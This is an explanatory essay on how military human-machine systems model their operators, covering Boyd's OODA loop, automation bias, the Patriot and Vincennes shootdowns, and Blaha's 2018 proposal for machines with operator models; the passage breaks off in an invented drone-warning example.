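# How military human-machine systems model their operators' intentions and mental state

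## Boyd's loop and what it says about the person inside it

In a military human-machine system, a person and a computer share the work of noticing what is happening, understanding it, choosing a response and carrying it out. Examples include a fighter pilot with an automatic recovery system and a missile crew whose console recommends targets. The operator is the person who flies, supervises or authorises the machine. Dividing the work sensibly depends on what the operator is trying to do and whether they are fit to do it at that moment. Some machines estimate both from the operator's actions, tasks or physiology. Others are built on assumptions about the operator, for instance that a crew member will check a recommendation before pressing the approve button.

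Armed forces commonly describe such decisions with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown the F-86 Sabre in the Korean War, developed it from the study of dogfights. In his model, the decision-makers on both sides were people. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) traces how Boyd extended the loop to strategy over two decades of briefings and how it influenced US Army and Marine Corps doctrine.

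Accounts differ on when the loop originated. Bryant, in *Modernizing Our Cognitive Model*, places it in the mid-1950s, in a study that credited American success over Korea to the better view from the F-86's cockpit. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, from Slightly East of New, a website devoted to Boyd's ideas, finds the term in use by the mid-1970s and adds that Boyd was still describing a plain sequence of four steps in 1989. The later dating looks safer because it draws on research in Boyd's own notes, while Bryant relies on secondary accounts. The confusion is partly due to Boyd never publishing his theories. According to INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, the definitive source is a collection of lecture slides.

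### The full diagram

Boyd's own sketch of the loop, which he made in June 1995 for his last briefing, is much more detailed than the popular version of four boxes in a circle. In it, the person observes outside information, unfolding circumstances and the results of their own interactions with the environment. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd labels the decision box "hypothesis" and the action box "test", so every act is partly an experiment.

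Orientation, in the middle of the loop, has five components that all affect one another. Genetic heritage covers what a human body and brain bring to any task, such as reaction times, or an inner ear that can mislead a pilot about which way is up. Cultural traditions are the habits of a squadron, a service or a society. Previous experience is what this particular person has seen and done. New information is what the person has just observed. Analysis and synthesis means taking apart the existing picture and building one that fits the new information better. In *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, a NATO conference paper that goes on to propose a machine loop containing a model of its operator, Blaha points out that operators bring their heritage, traditions and experience into the situation, while the new information and the analysis change as events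 unfold. Two pilots can therefore see the same radar contact on identical displays and understand the situation differently.

*The OODA Loop and Lean*, from Slightly East of New, describes arrows for "implicit guidance and control" that run from orientation directly to observation and to action. The arrow to observation represents how expectations steer attention, so a pilot who suspects an ambush looks towards the sun. The arrow to action bypasses the decision box, as when a practised pilot hears a missile warning and begins to turn before deciding to.

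Feedback then runs from decision and action to observation. A decision may simply be to look again before acting. In Blaha's reading, an action feeds back only to observation, so the outcome of a manoeuvre can affect the pilot's next choice only after the pilot has noticed it and fitted it into their understanding of the situation. A pilot who misses the outcome keeps making decisions based on a false understanding.

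A machine that shares the cockpit can record what the displays show and what the pilot does with the controls. It cannot directly observe orientation, which happens in the pilot's head and on which the rest of the loop depends. Because the implicit path lets the pilot act without an explicit decision, there may also be no decision for the machine to ask about.

### A description without a procedure

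Blaha states that the loop is a descriptive model and does not specify a process. An engineer who tried to program it would find no rule for weighing experience against new information, no method for generating hypotheses and no test for when to stop analyzing. Boyd often spoke about tempo, but Blaha notes that the diagram does not represent it in a way that helps with time-critical situations.

Bryant, who worked at Canada's defence research agency, makes a similar complaint about procedure and adds one about goals. Plans and intentions have no explicit place in the loop, so its decision-maker seems only to react to events. He also objects that the loop makes perception look as if it runs only upward from the senses, whereas people need prior concepts to pick out what matters. That objection fits the four-box drawing he reproduces better than Boyd's full diagram, which includes this downward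 influence as an arrow from orientation to observation. The point about goals is harder to answer. Blaha reads goals into the feedback from decision to observation, but she has to supply them herself because the diagram labels culture and experience but not what the pilot wants.

Several researchers tried to improve the loop for command and control, the military term for directing forces. In Blaha's summary, Rousseau and Breton's modified loop (M-OODA, 2004) gives each stage a process, a state and a control, which turns a vague account of thinking into parts a programmer could build. Their C-OODA (2005) includes the processes by which a person comes to understand a situation. Brehmer's dynamic OODA loop (2005) adds delays, which matter because a commander's information may be out of date by the time an order takes effect.

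Bryant proposed replacing Boyd's loop with CECA (critique, explore, compare, adapt), which gives the decision-maker two mental models, one of how the operation should unfold and one of how things currently stand. The person critiques the plan to find out what they need to know, explores to get that information, compares the two models and adapts when they differ. Evidence that contradicts the plan counts for more than evidence that confirms it, because only contradicting evidence forces a change. *Rethinking OODA* (2009), a journal article on the same framework, makes goal-oriented mental models its explicit premise. CECA therefore has a place for intention, which Boyd's diagram lacks, but it doesn't explain how an observer could work out which plan a person is following.

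### Intent and operator state

When a fighter rolls hard to the left and pulls into a steep turn, the pilot may be attacking another aircraft or dodging a missile. Or the pilot may be disoriented in cloud or unconscious, leaving nobody in control. For the first second or two, the bank angle, airspeed and heading could look much the same in all these cases.

Attack and evasion differ in intent, which is what the operator is trying to achieve and how they want it done. Loss of control concerns the operator's state, which is their present capacity to do the task, including workload, fatigue, attention and consciousness. Intent and state can vary separately. For example, a pilot can begin an attack and black out halfway through the turn, and the machine should then intervene even if it had inferred the attack correctly.

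The useful response depends on the pilot's intent and state. An attacking pilot could use target data, an evading pilot wants decoys and a quiet cockpit, and an unconscious pilot needs something else to level the wings. If the machine levels the wings while the pilot is dodging a missile, it may kill the pilot. A missile warning can help the machine infer intent, while slack hands on the stick can help it infer state. Knowing the mission also helps with intent. Jensen and Brehmer (2005) remark in *Sensemaking in the Fog of War* that pilots most likely interpret the aircraft around them differently in combat than when practising formation flying.

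Operator state includes mental workload and situation awareness. Mental workload is the demand that current tasks make on an operator's limited mental resources. It depends on the person as well as the tasks, since a manoeuvre that absorbs a novice leaves an expert free to talk on the radio. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A bored pilot on a long transit may have almost no workload and still not know that the fuel state has changed, so a sensor that measures workload well may not show whether the pilot is aware of the situation.

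Jensen and Brehmer caution that situation awareness presupposes a true situation to compare the operator's picture with. An experimenter running a simulator knows the true situation, but people in the field mostly learn only whether their actions had the effect they expected. Jensen and Brehmer use a separate word, sensemaking, for coming to understand a situation in terms of what to do about it.

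Trust is the operator's expectation that the machine will help when relying on it is risky. An operator with too little trust ignores good advice, while too much encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This bias is especially dangerous when a crew has only seconds to check, as in air defence. An operator is out of the loop when they are too detached from an automated process to notice a fault or take over in time. This can happen even to someone who must approve every shot, because the term does not refer to formal authority.

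### Automation that adapts

Engineers often divide what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting. These correspond roughly to Boyd's stages, and more closely to M-OODA's names for them (data-gathering, situation-understanding, action-selection and action-implementation). A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The modified commercial drones that Raska describes in Ukraine, which identify enemy positions and fix their location without satellite navigation, automate acquisition and much of the analysis. Missile defence also automates much of the action. The degree of automation can vary widely within selection alone. A machine may list several options, or it may pick one and proceed unless the operator objects. An operator who has only a few seconds to object has a very different job from one who chooses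 from a list.

Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to circumstances or the operator's state. The argument for it is that designers of fixed automation must choose one division of labour for all conditions. If the machine always does most of the work, the operator gradually falls out of the loop, but if it always does little, the operator is overwhelmed when several things go wrong at once. An adaptive system would leave work with the operator in quiet periods and take over some of it in a crisis.

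The trigger is the measured or predicted condition that makes the machine change its behaviour. It may be an outside event such as a missile launch, a forecast that the next few tasks will be too much for one person, or a reading from the operator's body. To interpret a reading or make a forecast, the machine needs an operator model, which is any internal representation it uses to predict or interpret the operator. The model can be as crude as a threshold on a heart-rate signal. An associate system, which follows the crew's tasks and offers or takes over work as a junior crew member might, needs a much richer model.

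Adaptation also gives the operator the extra task of keeping track of which jobs are theirs. A false trigger takes work away from someone who was coping, or gives it back to someone who isn't. The benefit therefore depends on the quality of the estimate and on how smoothly work is transferred between operator and machine, and a designer has to show that both are good enough in each system.

### The dispute over speed

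Much current writing on military AI treats the loop as a race. Bryant sets out a reasonable argument for this view, although he thinks the loop is a poor model of the mind. The side with the shorter cycle chooses and acts before its opponent has finished observing and orienting to the previous move, so the opponent is always responding to a past situation. Commands are also nested. A brigade's decisions depend on its battalions' reports, so time saved at lower levels helps every level above. Machines can react faster than people and take in more data. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, describes the hope that AI will speed up the loop as the conventional view, and cites writers who expect AI one day to make lethal decisions far faster than any human. That hope is hard to dispute for some tasks, such as responding to an incoming missile, which leaves no time for discussion.

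Critics argue that the conclusion that the shorter loop always wins misreads Boyd. INFORMS calls it an over-simplification of a man who detested over-simplification. Raska reads him as saying that the real advantage lay in shaping and disrupting the adversary's orientation, with speed as only one ingredient. Daniels argues that a side that races through its own loop may lose touch with what the adversary is doing, when it would have done better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage. He also doubts that a model of two pilots in similar aircraft can represent a whole command, where many people work at different paces and depend on one another. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 1*, from the US National Defense University, also considers the quality of decisions as well as their speed, though its subject is influence over beliefs, not weapons.

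The emphasis on speed comes from Boyd himself, who taught that pilots who cycled faster than their opponents gained a decisive edge, and who for years described the cycle as a simple sequence. The full diagram explains that speed differently. Its fastest route runs directly from orientation to action, so the quality of the action depends on the orientation, and a pilot who has misjudged the situation reaches the wrong action just as fast.

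Handing orientation to software is therefore a worry. Raska warns that systems trained on historical data may speed up sensemaking but add uncertainty, because several systems of varying reliability each reinterpret the same event before a person sees it. This mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't measure it. Jensen and Brehmer provide some data on whether the quality of sensemaking matters. They gave 16 teams of Swedish army captains six hours to write part of a brigade order, and told half the teams where every enemy unit was. Experts judged the plans, an observer graded the teams' sensemaking from video, and the two sets of ratings were related. The evidence is modest, because the detailed analysis covered only the two best and two worst plans in each condition, which tends to exaggerate any relation. Planning in a room is also very different from working in a cockpit.

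Daniels's other objection concerns human-machine teaming. Some of his technical points from 2021, such as the narrow limits of image recognition, are now dated, but his points about people hold up better. Operators may rely on the machine by default, and analysis tools can add to the cognitive load by producing material that somebody has to review. He also cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND in which machine speeds led to quicker escalation and machines were worse at responding to de-escalatory signals than people might be. A wargame can show that this is possible, but not how often it would happen.

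A faster machine does little to speed up a team when the operator's check takes most of the time. Suppose a console takes one second to classify a radar track and the operator needs fifteen to check the classification. Making the console ten times as fast saves 0.9 seconds out of sixteen. Any saving of more than a second has to come from the operator's check, and a crew under pressure to keep up with the machine can save that time most easily by checking less.

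## Air-defence crews who were assumed to be checking the machine

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the software wrongly reported an incoming missile. The operators were supposed to catch such errors but didn't, and nobody had established that they could. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reviewed the shootdowns for the Army. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he reports that designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to which functions the automation left to the operators, or whether people could reasonably perform them.

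### Two ways to fire a Patriot

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws the system's decision cycle as an OODA loop. The radar detects an object and the software classifies it. The crew uses outside information and context to judge whether the object is hostile and a valid target. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

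Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and the radar picture more ambiguous. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for an operator to direct each step of an engagement. Hawley argued in an unpublished 1992 paper that the Army was heading for trouble. His main objection was that the automatic mode gave operators very few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

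### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot battery picked up the aircraft, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The descending Tornado had met the software's criteria for such a missile. They were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

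The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard.

The crew did check the classification, but their check added little because it relied on the lack of an IFF reply, which the software had already used as one of the characteristics of a hostile missile. An independent check needed evidence from outside the battery, and the crew had almost none. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The RAF inquiry thought that a better view of the wider operation would probably have helped them to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

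The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if the transponder had no power, but the inquiry still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

American and British investigators gave these facts different weight. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, reports US Central Command's conclusion that the transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had followed existing procedures. The RAF inquiry also found fault with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the battery's isolation and the planning of the aircraft's route. The British account explains more, because a transponder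 failure accounts for the missing reply but not for why the software classified an aircraft following the published return-to-base procedure as a missile.

The inquiry also found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and engage early, since a crew that waits for more evidence about a real anti-radiation missile may be killed and its radar destroyed.

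The radar tracked the Tornado's path correctly, but the software misinterpreted it. In Boyd's terms, observation succeeded and the error began in orientation. The crew were supposed to correct the error using their experience and outside information, but their experience was with generic threats and the outside information did not reach them.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But in automatic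 mode a ready launcher fires at a hostile track, and the first available launcher did. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and guided the interceptor into the F/A-18. *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television investigation (Riggs, 2004), names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30.

The precaution had added a human decision, but the director either did not know or did not remember that this decision would launch the missiles. The false track was a failure of observation, whereas the order failed between decision and action, because the batteries were in a mode in which an instruction to prepare caused a launch.

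Official and insider accounts differ on the first part of this sequence. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's 2007 report also describes the aircraft as misclassified, but his 2017 account describes a radar track with no aircraft behind it. Better software for telling aircraft from missiles would help if the radar had detected the F/A-18 and mislabelled it, but not if the track was false. The 2017 account gives a specific mechanism, but it is one insider's recollection after fourteen years. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in these incidents.

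An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Attention, training and trust

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage. Hawley counts eleven engagements by US units, two of them friendly fire, and calls that 18% rate unacceptable. The same errors look rare by the Board's figures. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, which gave millions of opportunities to mistake a friend for an enemy.

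Both descriptions are accurate, and a crew needs to understand how both can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, this would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. Nearly a third of the missile symbols on the screens would be friendly aircraft, even though the software had handled 99.99% of sorties correctly. After long experience with a reliable system, a crew could easily come to trust the few alerts that most needed checking.

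The Army encouraged that trust. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this did not reach operator training or battle procedures. The organisation's culture instead stressed "trusting the system without question". The Army's own board criticised training that relied on rote drills where judgement was needed, and the branch tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers controlling engagements had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had weakened.

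Attention was a separate problem. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to establish vigilance in a job made up of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at watching automation for long periods when almost nothing happens. When an alert comes, operators who are out of the loop have to work out what is happening and decide what to do within the same minute. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if human control is formally required.

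The evidence for automation bias is weaker than the evidence for poor training. Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people and watched Patriot crews train in 2004, but they did not measure how readily the crews of 2003 accepted the software's output. In the Tornado case, bias is hard to separate from obedience, because the crew followed their rules and had little information that contradicted the screen. A more sceptical crew with the same minute and the same information might also have fired. The RAF inquiry, the Army board and Hawley all found that training was poor. Hawley had a stake in the diagnosis, having predicted it in 1992, but he was careful not to put too much of the blame on the operators.

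After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. That prevented hasty launches but made the system nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask for approval. The Army later added oversight of engagement decisions and taught trainees how to query the system's classifications. According to Hawley, the Army had not substantially lengthened training by 2017, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

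### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The crew made the mistake even though their computer had the correct information. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* gives the death toll as 290. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), conducted by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

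The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Flight 655, an airliner, took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. An operator selected the new track for an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the equipment still accepted replies only from an area near the airfield. It displayed a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The operator attributed this code to the airliner, which had been transmitting a civilian code throughout, and reported it as an F-14 fighter.

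The crew then got the altitude wrong. The recordings show the aircraft climbing through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots in the last minute before launch. Several people in the control room remembered it as descending, at about 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the rest of the team, repeatedly announced over the ship's internal circuit that it was losing height, eventually shouting. The air-warfare adviser repeated this to the captain, Will Rogers, without looking at his own console, which would have shown a climb. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large displays in front of him could not show altitude in real time. He decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he first learned of a possible threat.

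Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator's behaviour might be "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered two simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out the falling range and others heard it as altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his screen. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the aircraft's actual altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. Some of the apparent misreadings during the engagement may therefore have been errors of memory. Scenario fulfillment is a plausible reading of the testimony, but the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and could not test it.

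The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist of Central Command wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it was decisive, because the aircraft was closing on the ship, did not answer warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied solely on the combat system's data.

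The captain of the nearby frigate Sides noted the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. He was under less pressure than the Vincennes crew, since the airliner was heading for their ship, so his example can't show how much stress contributed to their error. It does show that the track, as another crew saw it at the time, could support the right conclusion.

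In Boyd's full diagram, the altitude error lies on the arrow from orientation back to observation. Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly, but a team that expected an attack heard a descent and did not look for a climb. The IFF error arose differently, because the equipment received a real military code and the interface made it easy to attach that code to the wrong aircraft. Crowe's statement that the system performed as designed therefore does little to defend the design.

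Fogarty recommended making the IFF query follow the selected track and adding an option to show altitude on the large displays. Crowe wanted the displays to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The inquiry also called for research on stress and asked whether the Navy should establish a psychological profile for people in these jobs. According to the Los Angeles Times, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the investigation would lead to psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. Such testing is used to select people in advance and gives the machine no information about how a particular operator is coping during a fight.

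### What experiments add

Inquiries mostly examine engagements that went wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of human control in air defence, covers Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns, and the losses of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes a later American case to many problems, some of them systemic. These cases provide little evidence of how often operators correctly overrule a machine, because a correct refusal to fire rarely leads to an inquiry.

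Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with suggestions from a decision aid. They varied whether they described the aid as a human analyst or an AI system, and whether they described it as highly tested, to see what made people defer to its advice.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Deference also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves and how the aid's testing was described. This pattern is compatible with Hawley's account of Patriot crews, who knew the system well enough to run its drills but not well enough to know when it failed. The parallel is loose, however, because general knowledge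 of AI is not the same as knowing one weapon's faults.

The result is credible for the public because the sample was large and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Applying it to a missile crew requires more caution, since the participants were ordinary adults who risked nothing by being wrong and had no commander or rules of engagement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) studies a group closer to such crews. It compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on automation bias and on algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice. Cadets are still an imperfect substitute for a trained crew. Comparing them with civilians can reveal an effect of military education or of who chooses a military career, but not the effect of months spent watching a console that is nearly always right.

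### How long people check AI targeting tools

For air defence, official inquiries give reasonably firm times of about a minute for the Tornado and less than four minutes for Flight 655. The evidence on AI tools that recommend targets on the ground is much poorer. The best-known figure is about 20 seconds per target, which an Israeli intelligence officer gave to the magazine +972 for its April 2024 investigation of Lavender, software that it said the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation relied on six such officers, all unnamed, and reported that the check served mainly to confirm that the person was male.

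The Israel Defense Forces disputed this account and denied using an AI system to identify militants. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently, but they didn't give their own figure for review time. The 20 seconds are therefore an insider's estimate of one practice during one period of the war. The figure isn't a measured average and doesn't describe other armed forces.

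Time alone is also a poor measure of checking. A reviewer may need only twenty seconds to compare a recommendation with an independent source already on the screen, but would gain little from an hour spent with only the data that produced the recommendation. The Patriot crew's IFF query was not an independent check, although waiting would have helped them because the Tornado's changing path was new evidence.

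### Would an operator model have helped?

A monitor of attention or workload would probably not have saved the Tornado. The battery's crew noticed the alert, made the required query and acted within the time they had. But they lacked information, and the battery's computer could have detected this without estimating their mental state, because the data link and IFF codes were missing from its own equipment. A designer could have made the system require stronger evidence before labelling a track as a missile when these were missing. The RAF inquiry's findings point to similarly direct remedies, namely narrower classification criteria, better communications and training in recognising false alarms.

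The F/A-18 incident is a stronger argument for modelling intent. If the system had been able to detect that the tactical director wanted only to prepare the launchers, it could have held the launch. But the director gave the order to other people, and the system received only a change in the launchers' status. That change would have been the same if the director had wanted to fire, so any inference about intent would have been a guess. Separate commands for preparing and firing would have removed the ambiguity, as would a warning that a ready launcher was about to engage. Either would add a delay of a few seconds, which is a serious drawback when the incoming missile is real.

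The operators' state mattered on the Vincennes, but a stress sensor would have been of little use. The ship was turning hard and firing its guns, so the sensor would have shown high stress in much of the room, including in people who were reading their screens correctly. The coordinator's shouting had already made his agitation obvious. A display that showed the aircraft was climbing would have helped whether or not anybody was under stress.

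Better displays might still not have been enough, since the adviser had the correct altitude in front of him and did not look. That leaves a narrow case for an operator model. A machine that could follow the crew's reports would have detected that they described a descent while its own track showed a climb, and it could have interrupted to warn them of the contradiction. Understanding speech in a noisy control room was well beyond the computers of 1988. Even if a machine could have done it, people who were already ignoring one accurate readout would have had to notice the warning in the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire.

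## A 2018 proposal for a machine loop that contains a model of its operator

Leslie Blaha, then a cognitive scientist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, proposed a general design for a machine that contains a model of its operator. She wrote it for a 2018 NATO meeting in Bordeaux on AI and military decisions, which drew about 300 experts, according to Poland, in *NATO focuses on big data and artificial intelligence*. Boyd had used his loop to anticipate an adversary's decisions. Blaha applies the same reasoning to teammates, because a machine that can predict when its operator is about to make a mistake or need help can intervene. She specifies no software and reports no experiment, so the evidence for her proposal has to come from other people's work.

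### The machine's own loop

Blaha keeps Boyd's four stages and the arrows between them. In the Observe stage, the machine takes in sensor readings, images, sound and network messages as fast as its bandwidth and sampling rates allow. It also records its own activity whenever it is switched on.

The Orient stage differs most from Boyd's. Chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, since a processor's physical layout makes some computations fast and others slow. The operating system replaces cultural traditions because it sets the formats and languages that every program must use. Previous experience is replaced by what Blaha calls machine intelligence, which consists of trained algorithms, their parameters and any stored databases. "New information" and "analysis and synthesis" keep their names but work differently. In the Patriot that shot down the Tornado, for example, the criteria for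 recognising an anti-radiation missile would count as machine intelligence, and the missing IFF reply as new information.

The correspondence is uneven. Culture affects what a person notices and cares about, while an operating system mostly affects which programs can run together. The machine intelligence box covers nearly everything that would explain why a machine mistook an aircraft for a missile.

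In the Decide stage, the machine chooses among the responses its programming or training allows, and may make many decisions in parallel. In the Act stage, it mostly changes things inside itself, such as which data it processes and what it displays, though it can also turn a camera or move a vehicle. Blaha expects people will rarely let machines take actions known to harm humans, particularly in war, although Patriot's automatic mode was already an exception when she wrote.

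### The Human Models node

A machine with only these parts could work alone. To make it a teammate, Blaha adds a sixth part, called Human Models, to the Orient stage. It contains mathematical or computational representations of the operator, which the machine uses to estimate the operator's present condition and predict what they will do next. Human Models has links in both directions to the other five parts, so a new sensor reading can change the estimate of the operator, and that estimate can change how the machine interprets the operator's next input.

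The proposal's example is a future fighter that monitors more than 1,000 streams of data about its own condition. According to the proposal, engineers know how to model an aircraft, but this one would also need several models of its pilot. A behavioural model would estimate from control movements whether the pilot is carrying out a particular manoeuvre. A physiological model would estimate whether the flight conditions put the pilot at risk of passing out from lack of oxygen. Another model would estimate from the pilot's voice whether they are calm, and a model of social behaviour would estimate whether they trust the drone flying as their wingman.

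These models could easily conflict. If the fighter were climbing steadily along its planned route while the cabin was losing pressure, the behavioural model would indicate a normal climb, but the physiological model would indicate that the pilot may be about to lose consciousness. Blaha acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to combine a machine's reasoning about the pilot with its reasoning about the aircraft, or how best to explain the result to the pilot and to commanders on the ground. She also gives no threshold at which the machine should act on an estimate.

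Many of the models she has in mind are cognitive architectures, which are programs that perform a task with the same mental steps and limits that psychologists attribute to people. ACT-R is one of the most widely used. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* describes its separate modules for seeing, moving and keeping track of goals, its memory for facts, and its memory for skills, which are stored as if-then rules. A pilot model built in ACT-R has to look at a display before it can use the information there, and it can forget, so it can predict delays and mistakes as well as correct actions.

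Blaha (2019), in *Cognitive Models as a Computational Correlate of Theory of Mind*, argues that such models could give a machine what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others. In her view, a program that only matches sequences of actions to known patterns could react to an operator but could not anticipate the operator's next action from their beliefs. She leaves open whether the machine needs a complete cognitive architecture for this, which would take far more work to build and check than a model of one or two things about the operator.

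### Two ways to join the loops

When the loops are concurrent, the person and the machine work independently and exchange messages. Blaha, Jasper and Cottam had already described teams this way in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teams with Process Algebras* (2017), as processes that have a common goal and a means of communicating but no shared memory. A message from the machine is one of many things the operator could observe, so they may not see it immediately and may then need time to work out what it means. A drone in contested airspace can operate like this for long periods with little or no contact.

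When the loops are integrated, one agent's action is the other's observation. A satellite controller sees only what the machine displays, and the machine learns what the controller wants only from their inputs. Blaha proposes that the display show the machine's decisions as well as its actions, so the operator can judge how far to rely on it. Models of the operator would help the machine interpret the operator's inputs. An integrated loop stops if either agent leaves. During a change of shift, a flexible system could continue as a concurrent process until the next operator arrived, but it would miss anything only a person would have noticed.

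A fighter pilot works in both ways. The pilot can look out of the window without the machine's help, but can see a radar contact 50 miles away only on the display. In the slides for her proposal, *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Decision Making*, Blaha (2018) adds a merged arrangement in which the result depends on both agents acting at once, as in pinball.

Blaha points out that the machine, as well as the operator, can be out of the loop. It may miss something the operator has communicated and continue with incomplete information, as Aegis did when it could not receive the Vincennes crew's spoken reports of a descent. It may also have a poor model of its operator and draw logical conclusions that don't match what the operator is doing. Patriot's automatic mode contained a very crude operator model, which treated a ready launcher as permission to fire.

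Blaha expects that machines will have to share responsibility for such failures if people treat them as equal teammates. Because a machine cannot be held accountable for a mistake as an officer can, the responsibility would in practice fall on designers, who would have to specify what information the machine needs about its operator and test whether it obtains it.

### A warning that arrives while the operator is busy

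The delays in this example are invented. One operator supervises several drones, and one of the drones will come within range of a missile battery in 60 seconds. The operator is identifying a vehicle in another drone's video, which will take 30 more seconds. They will then see the warning, take 10 seconds to understand it and 5 to enter a new route.

One machine is built on the assumption that operators attend to warnings immediately. It displays the message and allows 20 seconds for a reply, which is enough for someone who starts reading at once. When no reply comes, it turns the drone around. The operator looks up ten seconds later and finds the task abandoned. Without the intervention, they would have rerouted the drone at 45 seconds, with 15 seconds to spare.

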